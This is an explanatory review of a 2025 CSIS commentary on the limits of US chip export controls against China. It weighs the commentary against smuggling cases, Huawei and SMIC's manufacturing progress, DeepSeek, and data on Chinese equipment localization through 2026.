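# The CSIS commentary "The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge"

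## What the commentary argues and the controls it is about

*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* is a short commentary by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell (2025), published on 14 April 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington. It is about the US export controls meant to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a government licence for it. The commentary argues that the controls delay China only briefly, spur it towards self-sufficiency and reduce American firms' revenue, so support for the US chip industry matters more. Readers often confuse the commentary with *Balancing the Ledger*, a longer CSIS report on the same controls that Shivakumar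 and his colleagues published on 21 February 2024.

All three authors wrote for Renewing American Innovation, a CSIS programme whose stated aim is to build public appreciation of the networks and institutions behind American prosperity. Shivakumar directed the programme at the time. He had earlier run the Innovation Policy Forum at the US National Academies, according to his CSIS biography, and is now a non-resident expert at CSIS. Wessner is a non-resident senior adviser to the programme, and Howell is a trade lawyer who specialises in semiconductors. They approach export controls from the perspective of industrial policy and are most interested in what the controls do to the industry they are supposed to protect.

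### Chips, machines and rules

A chip, or semiconductor device, is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, most of which can run at the same time, so developers spread the work over thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) in a data centre. Fast processors also need fast memory. In CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls of 2022 to 2024, Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher describe a "memory wall", where the processor sits idle whenever data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory, which stacks layers of memory close to the processor, raises the data flow from about 25 gigabytes a second to 3.35 terabytes, more than 130 times as much. A developer without the best processors and memory can still train models with a larger number of weaker chips, but wastes a good deal of money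 and electricity.

Few companies supply these goods. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the leading AI processors, and foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs), above all TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for chip design software. In 2023, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea held 53 and 38 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, and Micron of the United States held practically all the rest. Chipmaking equipment comes mostly from American, Dutch and Japanese companies, including Applied Materials and Lam Research, whose machines deposit and etch thin layers of material, and KLA, whose machines inspect the result.

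The Dutch company ASML is the most important company in lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern onto silicon with light. Engineers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a more advanced chip. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The factories can print finer details than the machines' resolution normally allows by printing one complicated pattern as several simpler ones, a technique called multi-patterning.

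The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Some apply to particular buyers. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive specified US technology without a licence. The Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), points out that a subsidiary BIS has not named can still buy the technology. BIS closed that gap in September 2025 with an "affiliates rule", then suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a truce with China. The suspension is scheduled to end on 9 November 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Other controls apply to particular products and cover China as a whole. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign companies make abroad with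 US technology, so the US government can forbid a Taiwanese foundry to make chips for a Chinese customer.

### The controls from 2019 to December 2026

When the commentary appeared, the main measures were these, as the Congressional Research Service and the 2024 report date them:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The first Trump administration bars US firms from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, without a licence. |
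| May 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that any firm makes for Huawei with US technology. |
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them across the whole of China. |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for the Chinese market. |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and further equipment, applies the foreign direct product rule to equipment, and puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List. |
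| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announces in May that it will not enforce it. |
| March 2025 | The second Trump administration adds 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. |

BIS kept rewriting its rules because Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within them. In 2022 BIS set limits on a chip's processing score (4,800 on the BIS scale) and on the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia left the processing power of its A100 largely unchanged, cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. In 2023 BIS dropped the speed test and added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area, so that the rules would also cover small but efficient chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, a reduced version of its H100 that stayed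 under the new limits.

The H20 was the first chip on which the Trump administration reversed its position. The administration restricted it in April 2025, according to *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. A Congressional Research Service table dates the restriction to May, but the notes cite an Nvidia filing of 9 April. The ban therefore came within days of the commentary, which does not mention the chip. In June the United States and China agreed that China would license exports of rare earths and the United States would allow licensed sales of the H20, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. Washington reversed the ban in July and issued licences in August, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

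In December 2025 President Trump made a larger concession, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, again in exchange for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under the formal rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States, the sales may not divert foundry capacity from American orders, and the recipient must screen its own customers. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

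Later in 2026 policy tightened again, against Chinese companies that get their computing power outside China. On 31 May BIS confirmed that sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in any country still need a licence, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Chinese developers could still use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power over the internet. In November BIS (2026) announced a rule to bring such remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

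According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, equal to 2,500 chips that each just reach the 2022 limit. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for users headquartered in the US. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

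In December 2026, the controls are looser than in April 2025 for certain Nvidia and AMD chips and tighter for Chinese firms that do their computing abroad. The 2025 changes loosened controls on finished chips and design software but left the restrictions on chipmaking equipment in place, which matters for the commentary's argument.

### The argument, step by step

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell follow Gregory Allen, another CSIS analyst, in describing the October 2022 controls as an attempt to deny China high-end chips, the means to make its own, and the components for building its own chipmaking equipment. They argue that controls cannot achieve these aims for long.

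1. The controls worked at first. They disrupted China's chip industry, drove up some prices and forced companies to cut staff.
2. Controlled goods leak. Factories turn out chips by the million, and chips are small and easy to hide; design software can cross a border unseen. Equipment is another matter, since makers build it in small lots and it is heavy and hard to transport, install and maintain. The authors call restrictions on it "potentially effective".
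3. China has responded with a national drive for self-sufficiency, which they consider more important than the smuggling. Beijing used to put most of its money into manufacturing, on the assumption that Western technology would stay available. Now it is also paying for research on a large scale.
4. American and allied firms lose sales in China, and with them revenue that pays for their own research. As their presence there shrinks, they also see less of what Chinese competitors are doing.
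5. China does not need to match the best Western technology. Workarounds may be less efficient and less profitable, but "nearly as good" products can meet Chinese needs, win market share and earn the money for the next round of development.
6. Controls are therefore "at best a short-term palliative". Public support for the chip industries of the United States and its allies has to do the main work, on a scale that may go beyond what American policy normally allows.

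The fourth and fifth steps describe the same shift in revenue. A sale that Nvidia loses in China may go to Huawei, and each company spends part of its revenue on its next generation of chips. If the market works this way, a control can narrow the gap it was meant to widen. The controls may have strengthened the drive described in the third step, but they did not start it. China adopted a national semiconductor policy in 2014, as the Congressional Research Service notes, eight years before the October 2022 controls. Allen emphasizes this in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

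The fifth step, and with it the whole argument, is stronger for ordinary electronics than for the advanced AI that Washington had in mind in 2022. People will still buy a phone or a network router with a somewhat slower processor. But a country that trains the largest AI models on weaker chips needs more of them, and how many it can produce depends on its chipmaking equipment, the one category in which the authors think controls can work.

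The commentary also never specifies how long "short-term" is. It says the controls "briefly set back" China's efforts, but not by how many months or years, or how long a delay would have to be to justify the cost. Not all Biden administration officials expected a permanent barrier. The 2024 report quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, on a plan that would achieve much of its purpose in "five or six years". Someone who wants a few years' lead while AI is advancing quickly could accept nearly every step of the argument above and still judge the controls a success.

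The commentary says that keeping the most advanced chip technology from China "makes sense from a national security perspective", and it does not argue for repeal or name any control that Washington should drop. It rejects the idea that restrictions can replace research funding, trained engineers and factories at home.

### What changed after the 2024 report

Much of this was already in the 2024 report, which found that the controls had done real damage to Chinese chipmakers but had also reduced American sales and increased Chinese investment. The report said there was "no way back" to pre-pandemic supply chains, since the United States would not accept the old dependence and China no longer trusted the United States as a supplier. The 2025 commentary does not repeat that phrase, but neither text proposes undoing the controls.

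The earlier report, published in 2024 by the same authors, paid far more attention to how the controls might work better. It described gaps between American and allied rules. Japan had no equivalent of the Entity List, Dutch controls covered only a few products, and allied companies could still trade with China through overseas subsidiaries. On allied rules, the commentary says only that the allies imposed similar controls after a major diplomatic effort. The 2024 report also complained that BIS had too few resources for its job, with fewer than 600 employees and about $200 million a year. It wanted government and industry to map chip supply chains together, because even the companies in them often do not know who supplies their suppliers. The 2025 commentary omits both points, which makes the limits of export controls look more inherent than they did in the earlier report, where part of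 the trouble was attributed to thin staffing and loose coordination, problems a government can address.

The authors also came to see China as more innovative. In 2024 they wrote that China had historically been unable to produce significant innovations in microelectronics on its own, and that this "quite possibly remains the case today", though recent developments hinted at a change. By April 2025 they were calling China "an innovation juggernaut". New events explain some of the shift, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of an AI model in January 2025. But the authors also interpreted older evidence differently. In 2024 they cited the view that SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, could make 7 nm chips for Huawei because it had obtained foreign machines through gaps in the controls. In 2025 they presented SMIC's chips for Huawei as a sign that Huawei was freeing itself from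 American technology, and didn't mention the foreign machines.

The three have since taken this argument further. In *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by CSIS in March 2026, they call faster adoption of Chinese chips and equipment the "principal effect" of the controls and report that Beijing is discouraging purchases of American chips even where Washington now permits them. They also grant that the equipment controls have, for now, kept China from producing chips beyond the 7 nm node. Their September 2026 report, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and recommends targeted restrictions together with sustained investment at home.

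## Smuggling and Chinese technical advances: the evidence from cases

The commentary relies mostly on individual cases from 2024 and early 2025 to show that technology is leaking and that China is advancing. A month earlier, in March 2025, Gregory Allen had covered many of the same events in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He agrees that controls can at best slow China down, but he values the delay much more highly. Several of the cases look different by December 2026.

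### Smuggled servers

The largest smuggling case in the CSIS commentary comes from Singapore. In 2024 three men reportedly set up a company called "Luxuriate Your Life" and bought $390 million worth of Dell and Supermicro servers containing restricted Nvidia processors. The servers went to Malaysia, and Singapore charged the men with fraud for deceiving the two manufacturers. The case is good evidence that a new company could buy restricted hardware in bulk, but the commentary doesn't trace the servers beyond Malaysia, so it is unclear how much of the hardware reached China.

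Allen's CSIS report gives more evidence on the volume of smuggling, though much of it comes from smugglers. In mid-2024 journalists at The Information, a technology news site, interviewed members of eight networks, each of which produced evidence of more than $100 million in Chinese sales. That makes at least $800 million if none of the sales overlapped. Some smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when Chinese buyers could still legally get chips that were nearly as good.

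U.S. prosecutors have since pursued such networks too. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Suppliers also smuggled high-bandwidth memory into China by shipping it attached to processors that did not work, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

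### The dies Huawei got from TSMC

Huawei's deception of TSMC was probably a bigger leak than any of these. Huawei used shell companies to order dies, the individual chips cut from a silicon wafer, for its Ascend AI processors. TSMC could not legally make these dies for Huawei. Both the commentary and Allen put the total at about 2 million. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so Huawei had enough for about 1 million processors. About 75 per cent survive packaging, the step that joins the dies and memory into one unit, which leaves about 750,000. For comparison, Nvidia reportedly shipped about 1 million H20s to China in 2024.

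SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, would have needed months to make 2 million Ascend dies. Allen estimates that about 80 fit on a wafer. One of his sources says the yield, the share of dies that work fully, is only 20 per cent, so SMIC got about 16 good dies from each wafer. The table shows how long 2 million would take if SMIC used all its 7 nm production for Ascend dies and made no phone chips.

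| Yield | Wafers a month | Good dies per wafer | Wafers needed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 16 | 125,000 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 20,000 | 32 | 62,500 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 50,000 | 16 | 125,000 | 2.5 |

The top row uses Allen's figures for early 2025. The 40 per cent yield comes from a Financial Times report that Allen's sources rejected, and 50,000 wafers a month was SMIC's target for the end of 2025. Nearly all these inputs come from unnamed people. Government officials gave the number of dies, and industry sources gave the figures for packaging, yield and wafer output. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough for nearly 1.1 million processors at the same packaging rate.

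Huawei also needed memory, and it got most of that without smuggling. Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. By the same analysts' count, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of 13 million that China obtained from all suppliers. The 13 million were enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Allen argues that the controls lost the advantage of surprise, because news of the plan had leaked in August and buyers had months to prepare.

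The commentary cites Huawei as an example of both circumvention and growing independence from American technology. For AI chips the two overlap, because much of what looked like Chinese production was assembled from stockpiled foreign parts. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, cites a teardown of the 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, that found TSMC dies and Korean memory.

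### Huawei's phones and SMIC's best process

Phones are better evidence of independence. After the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology, the company returned in 2023 with a phone processor made by SMIC. The commentary cites a later SMIC-made chip, the Kirin 9000C, and reports that Huawei's Pura 70 phones contain 33 Chinese components and 5 foreign ones. In September 2026, Huawei said that its newest phone chip contained no American components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). Huawei had already said in 2019 that its phones contained no American parts.

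A count of components does not include the machines that made them. Allen notes that SMIC began producing 7 nm chips in July 2021, more than a year before the October 2022 equipment controls, using Dutch lithography machines and American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. By late 2024 the American tools were the bottleneck. According to his sources, SMIC solved the problem by buying tools from other Chinese factories, which had acquired them legally after telling American suppliers that they would make only older kinds of chips. These tools were already in China, so SMIC did not have to smuggle them in, which may be hard to do with equipment. The rules that failed were the ones that let a supplier sell to one Chinese factory but not to another.

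SMIC has since moved on to a process it calls N+3, which it used to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes the process as an evolution of 7 nm that is significantly less dense than commercial 5 nm. After SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory took the same chip apart, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reported a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6, an older process in the 7 nm family.

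SMIC reached that density without EUV by printing the finest layer of wiring in four steps, where TSMC needs two. The extra steps cost more and create more chances for error. The phone performs about as well as an Android flagship from three years earlier. Its efficiency is worse. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more work than Huawei's fastest core while using less than a quarter of the electricity.

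Allen predicted that Huawei and SMIC would most likely stay at 7 nm "or perhaps a flawed 5 nm" for many years. Twenty-one months later he is right, but his prediction is broad enough to allow for some further progress. STEEL Team and colleagues think SMIC's next process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm, and Allen could count that as the flawed 5 nm. They estimate that its successor, N+5, could reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre. If SMIC made chips that dense in volume before 2030, Allen would be clearly wrong.

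China may also build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to affect production until after 2030.

The commentary forecasts that Chinese research "could well" produce technologies that leapfrog the state of the art. This is harder to test, because the forecast gives no date and names no product. The closest example so far is LogicFolding, Huawei's method of splitting each part of a processor across two stacked dies, which shortens the wires between them. Huawei launched its first phone chip of this kind, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, describes the chip as a layer of computing circuits on top of a layer that holds mostly memory,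 both apparently made by SMIC.

This product is real and ingenious, but it doesn't put Huawei ahead. Huawei measures transistor density per unit of the chip's footprint, so a second layer counts towards the total. It hopes to reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031. STEEL Team and colleagues apply the same measure to an AMD chip due in 2026 and get 460 million.

### Huawei's AI chips after the stockpile

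In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's AI chip production to fall because it would run out of foreign memory. They estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, but that Chinese suppliers would provide enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. They thought Huawei could not make even 1 million chips without more foreign memory.

Huawei found a way around the shortage. Epoch AI estimates its 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, half of them Ascend 950PRs. This chip appears to use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity. It moves data at half the speed of the 910C, so Huawei sells it for the stage of AI work that depends least on memory speed, when a model reads a user's prompt. Patel and colleagues had dismissed this type of memory as unsuitable for leading models. The commentary described workarounds much like this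 one.

Huawei also shrank its dies. Defects land more or less at random, so the share of good dies falls exponentially as dies get larger. A 20 per cent yield on the old 666-square-millimetre die implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, a phone chip of 140 square millimetres would have a yield of about 70 per cent, which is at the top of the range that Allen's sources reported for SMIC. The Ascend 950's dies, at about 400 square millimetres, would have a yield of 38 per cent. About 140 of them fit on a wafer, so SMIC could get more than 50 good dies per wafer, up from 16, without improving its process.

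SMIC's yield in 2026 is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC still gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor.

Even so, Huawei's output is small next to Nvidia's. Epoch AI converts each company's production into the equivalent number of H100s, the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, and the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia will make equal 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, about a third of Huawei's chips still depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in.

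These are estimates, and others are lower. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites unnamed people who put Huawei's 2026 target at up to 1.6 million dies, enough for about 800,000 two-die chips. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei concedes it cannot meet demand, though it has brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

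Allen expected Huawei to have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two, and according to Epoch AI, it made 2.3 million in 2025 and 2026 combined. The commentary's phrase "nearly as good" describes these chips less accurately than it describes the phones. The most powerful Ascend of 2026 has about half the processing power of an H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

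### CXMT, Biren and the laboratory results

The most successful company among the commentary's cases is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese maker of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. The commentary quotes a report that China's share of the world memory market had risen from virtually zero to 5 per cent in five years and might double in 2025. Patel and colleagues later forecast that CXMT would make just under 15 per cent of the world's DRAM in 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the forecast is for share of production, but the trend is clearly upward.

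CXMT's products have improved too. STEEL Team and colleagues found both CXMT and Samsung memory in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phones, with CXMT's about one manufacturing generation behind. In September 2026, CXMT announced mass production of its next generation, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

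CXMT's rise is evidence of what a well-funded Chinese company can do with foreign machines, but it may not count for much against export controls, which barely affected the company. Patel and colleagues note that BIS had not put CXMT on the Entity List as of September 2025. CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, learned parts of the process from engineers at American and Japanese toolmakers, and could still buy leading equipment from Japan.

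Biren, a state-backed Shanghai designer of AI processors, has grown quickly from a small base. Its revenue rose nearly 2,000 per cent to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, according to Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, which implies only about $9 million a year earlier. Biren also has to find a manufacturer for its chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider the shortage of manufacturing capacity at SMIC a more immediate problem for China than chip design. Huawei is SMIC's most important customer and, in Allen's view, can limit what its rivals get. That may be why analysts of Huawei worry mainly about memory while smaller companies compete for wafers.

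Two of the commentary's examples are laboratory prototypes. In March 2025 a team at Peking University announced a transistor made from an ultra-thin, non-silicon material, which it said could run 40 per cent faster than TSMC's 3 nm devices on 10 per cent less energy. The same month, researchers from Peking University and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications presented a carbon nanotube chip that computes with three values instead of the usual two.

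Both materials may matter one day, but one fast transistor is very early evidence that either can be used in commercial processors. A modern processor contains billions of transistors, and a manufacturer has to make nearly all of them work, consistently across wafers, at a price customers will pay. Huawei's plans for the next five years rely on stacked silicon rather than either material.

### DeepSeek

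The commentary lists DeepSeek's R1 model among China's novel approaches to "chip design and production". This is odd because DeepSeek writes software and trained its models on American chips. R1 is relevant, however, to the broader claim that Chinese developers can do without the best hardware.

On one reading, scarcity made DeepSeek inventive. The company used the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who observed that many of DeepSeek's techniques are ideal for chips with that weakness. DeepSeek's engineers also wrote some of their code at a lower level than Nvidia's usual programming tools, something difficult that few developers attempt.

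Allen himself mostly blames the 2022 rule. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China, not knowing that it could turn a finished A100 into an A800 by blowing tiny fuses built into the chip. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Officials recognised the mistake by December 2022 but took another ten months to correct it, while Chinese companies legally bought enormous numbers of these chips. On this account, DeepSeek developed R1 when the controls had hardly begun to work.

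The well-known $5.576 million cost of DeepSeek's V3 model covers only the final training run and leaves out the hundreds of experiments before it. The figure is based on the 2,788,000 hours of processor time that DeepSeek reported, at $2 an hour. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

The two readings are compatible. The slower chips probably influenced which efficiencies DeepSeek looked for, but American laboratories were looking for efficiencies too, and DeepSeek's parent had been doing so before the controls existed. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He estimated that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

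In December 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest public American ones. That fits Allen's warning that the United States could not expect a lead of more than a year or two, even with very strict controls. The small gap is weaker evidence of progress in Chinese chips, because Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek served most of its users on Western hardware and that its attempt to use Huawei chips had delayed its next model.

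Other Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which the November 2026 rule restricts. Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (November 2026). If that happens, it will test the controls much better than R1 did.

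### How much leaks, and what would have happened anyway

The cases show clearly that restricted technology reaches China and that Chinese companies are improving, but they are a poor guide to how much gets through. "The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge" notes that the smuggling incidents were discovered by chance and infers that more smuggling has gone undetected. That is reasonable, but the same few discoveries would be consistent with a hidden trade twice as large as the known one or twenty times as large. Allen notes that Singapore was the billing address for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its most recent financial year but the shipping destination for only 2 per cent. This doesn't establish the scale of smuggling either, since companies often pay for equipment in one country and use it in another.

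It is even harder to know what China would have done without the controls. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited memory Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, over three times as many as Epoch AI estimates it is making. If both figures are roughly right, the memory controls are greatly reducing Huawei's chip production.

The case of Huawei and SMIC can support either side of the debate over export controls, because without them China might now have better AI chips but a weaker chip factory. In 2020 Huawei was about to have TSMC make a 7 nm AI chip for it, just as Beijing was ordering government agencies to replace foreign technology. Allen thinks the chip could have challenged Nvidia in China years ago if Washington had not intervened. But Huawei was then one of TSMC's largest customers, and if it had remained one, SMIC would not have had the customer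 that gave it the most reason to improve.

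## Self-sufficiency and US revenue: the evidence from figures

Two of the CSIS commentary's main claims are that export controls made China replace foreign chip technology faster and that they cost American companies revenue needed for research. Both claims are about whole industries, so individual cases cannot prove or disprove them. The commentary's evidence of faster replacement is mostly a list of new products, and the commentary calls the lost revenues "substantial" without giving an amount.

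### Wanting to replace imports and managing it faster

Gregory Allen tested the first claim in November 2024, five months before the commentary appeared. For his *True Impact* study, published by CSIS, he read Chinese policy documents and compared US trade statistics with figures from the accounts of the largest toolmakers in China, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

China's plans to replace foreign machines go back further than its national chip policy of 2014. A government science plan of 2006 already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. In September 2015 the roadmap for Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial strategy, set targets:

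- by 2020, Chinese suppliers would provide half of the equipment for processes between 90 and 32 nm;
- by 2025, they would provide 30 per cent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm, and China would make its own immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind;
- by 2030, China would make its own EUV machines.

Allen dates the modern controls from April 2018, when Washington cut off US exports to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. Five years later, Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment still had only 3.2 per cent of world sales. They supplied 9.6 per cent of the equipment that chip factories in China bought, though Bernstein, an equity research firm, put the share at 15 per cent. Almost all of what they supplied was for older kinds of chips.

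Allen accepts that the controls changed minds in China. After the ZTE case, Beijing told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. In 2019 Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese maker of flash memory, began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories, with more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff working on it full time. YMTC expected controls after seeing what had happened to others, although no significant US controls applied to it at that point. This supports the commentary's view of Chinese motives, but it also suggests that Washington could not have calmed such fears by dropping individual rules.

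The most useful point in Allen's study is the distinction between wanting to replace imports and replacing them faster. Chinese toolmakers need customers willing to try their machines, which the controls provide. But they also need parts and expertise, and the October 2022 controls cut off much of their supply. Until then, American companies could legally sell components and advice to Chinese toolmakers. Foreign toolmakers also trained the staff of Chinese chip factories and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes for them. On balance, the controls could either speed up or slow down the replacement of imports.

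Allen added up research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese chip toolmakers to test whether the 2022 controls had set off a boom. Spending had grown very rapidly since 2015 and kept growing after 2021, but somewhat more slowly. Such a boom should have shown up as faster growth.

Allen gives two possible explanations for the slowdown. Chinese toolmakers may have been hurt by the loss of foreign help, or Chinese factories may have temporarily bought fewer Chinese machines because they were stockpiling foreign ones. If stockpiling was the reason, the slowdown is not evidence that the controls were holding China back, and demand for Chinese machines would rise once the stockpiling ended.

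The data also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries and Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment, a lithography company, because neither publishes its accounts. This gap is serious because Huawei has been under US controls longer than almost any other company.

### Chinese equipment in 2025 and 2026

Chinese toolmakers have grown a good deal since Allen's study. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts their share of the Chinese market at 23.2 per cent in 2025, up from 8 per cent in 2021. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports a higher figure from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, 35 per cent against a target of 30 per cent.

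| Estimate of Chinese toolmakers' share in China | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yole Group | 8% | – | – | 23.2% |
| Allen, for CSIS | – | 9.6% | – | – |
| Bernstein | – | 15% | – | – |
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | – | – | 25% | 35% |

The two estimates for 2025 are far apart. SEMI, the equipment industry's association, puts Chinese spending on equipment that year at $49.3 billion, so the difference between the estimates is worth almost $6 billion. Sources also disagree about what the 35 per cent measures. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* treats it as a share of all the equipment in use, but it is probably a share of purchases. Factories keep their machines for years, so the share of equipment in use could rise ten points in one year only if nearly every new machine were Chinese.

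Yole's series is the best guide to the trend because the same firm produced its first and last figures, and the last is nearly triple the first, four years earlier. Chinese toolmakers also rose in the sales rankings. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reports that three were among the world's top 20 in 2025, compared with one in 2022, and that the largest, Naura, rose from eighth place to fifth.

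These figures support the commentary more strongly than anything Allen had in 2024, but they do not isolate the effect of the controls. Part of the rise is due to a government order. Beijing reportedly approves factory expansions only if at least half of the new equipment is Chinese (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). TrendForce (2026) cites a report that calls US sanctions a key catalyst for the drive and gives a further target of 70 per cent for older processes by 2027. But Beijing had already set localization targets in 2015 and might have issued such an order without the controls.

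Progress also depends on how hard a machine is to build. Chinese suppliers are quickly replacing foreign ones in etching and deposition, where their share has passed 40 per cent, but Yole calls lithography the industry's most significant long-term challenge. Allen, citing Bernstein, had likewise argued that technical and market complexity predicted China's progress in each part of the chip industry better than the strictness of the controls did. China has also come to dominate solar equipment, which the United States never placed under export controls.

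The best evidence on what the controls caused comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It compares Chinese companies on Washington's restriction lists with Chinese companies that were not listed. The listed companies dropped American suppliers and took on new Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers barely changed. This is good evidence that controls cause companies to switch suppliers. But the data count business relationships, and a factory can sign up a new supplier long before that supplier's machines work well.

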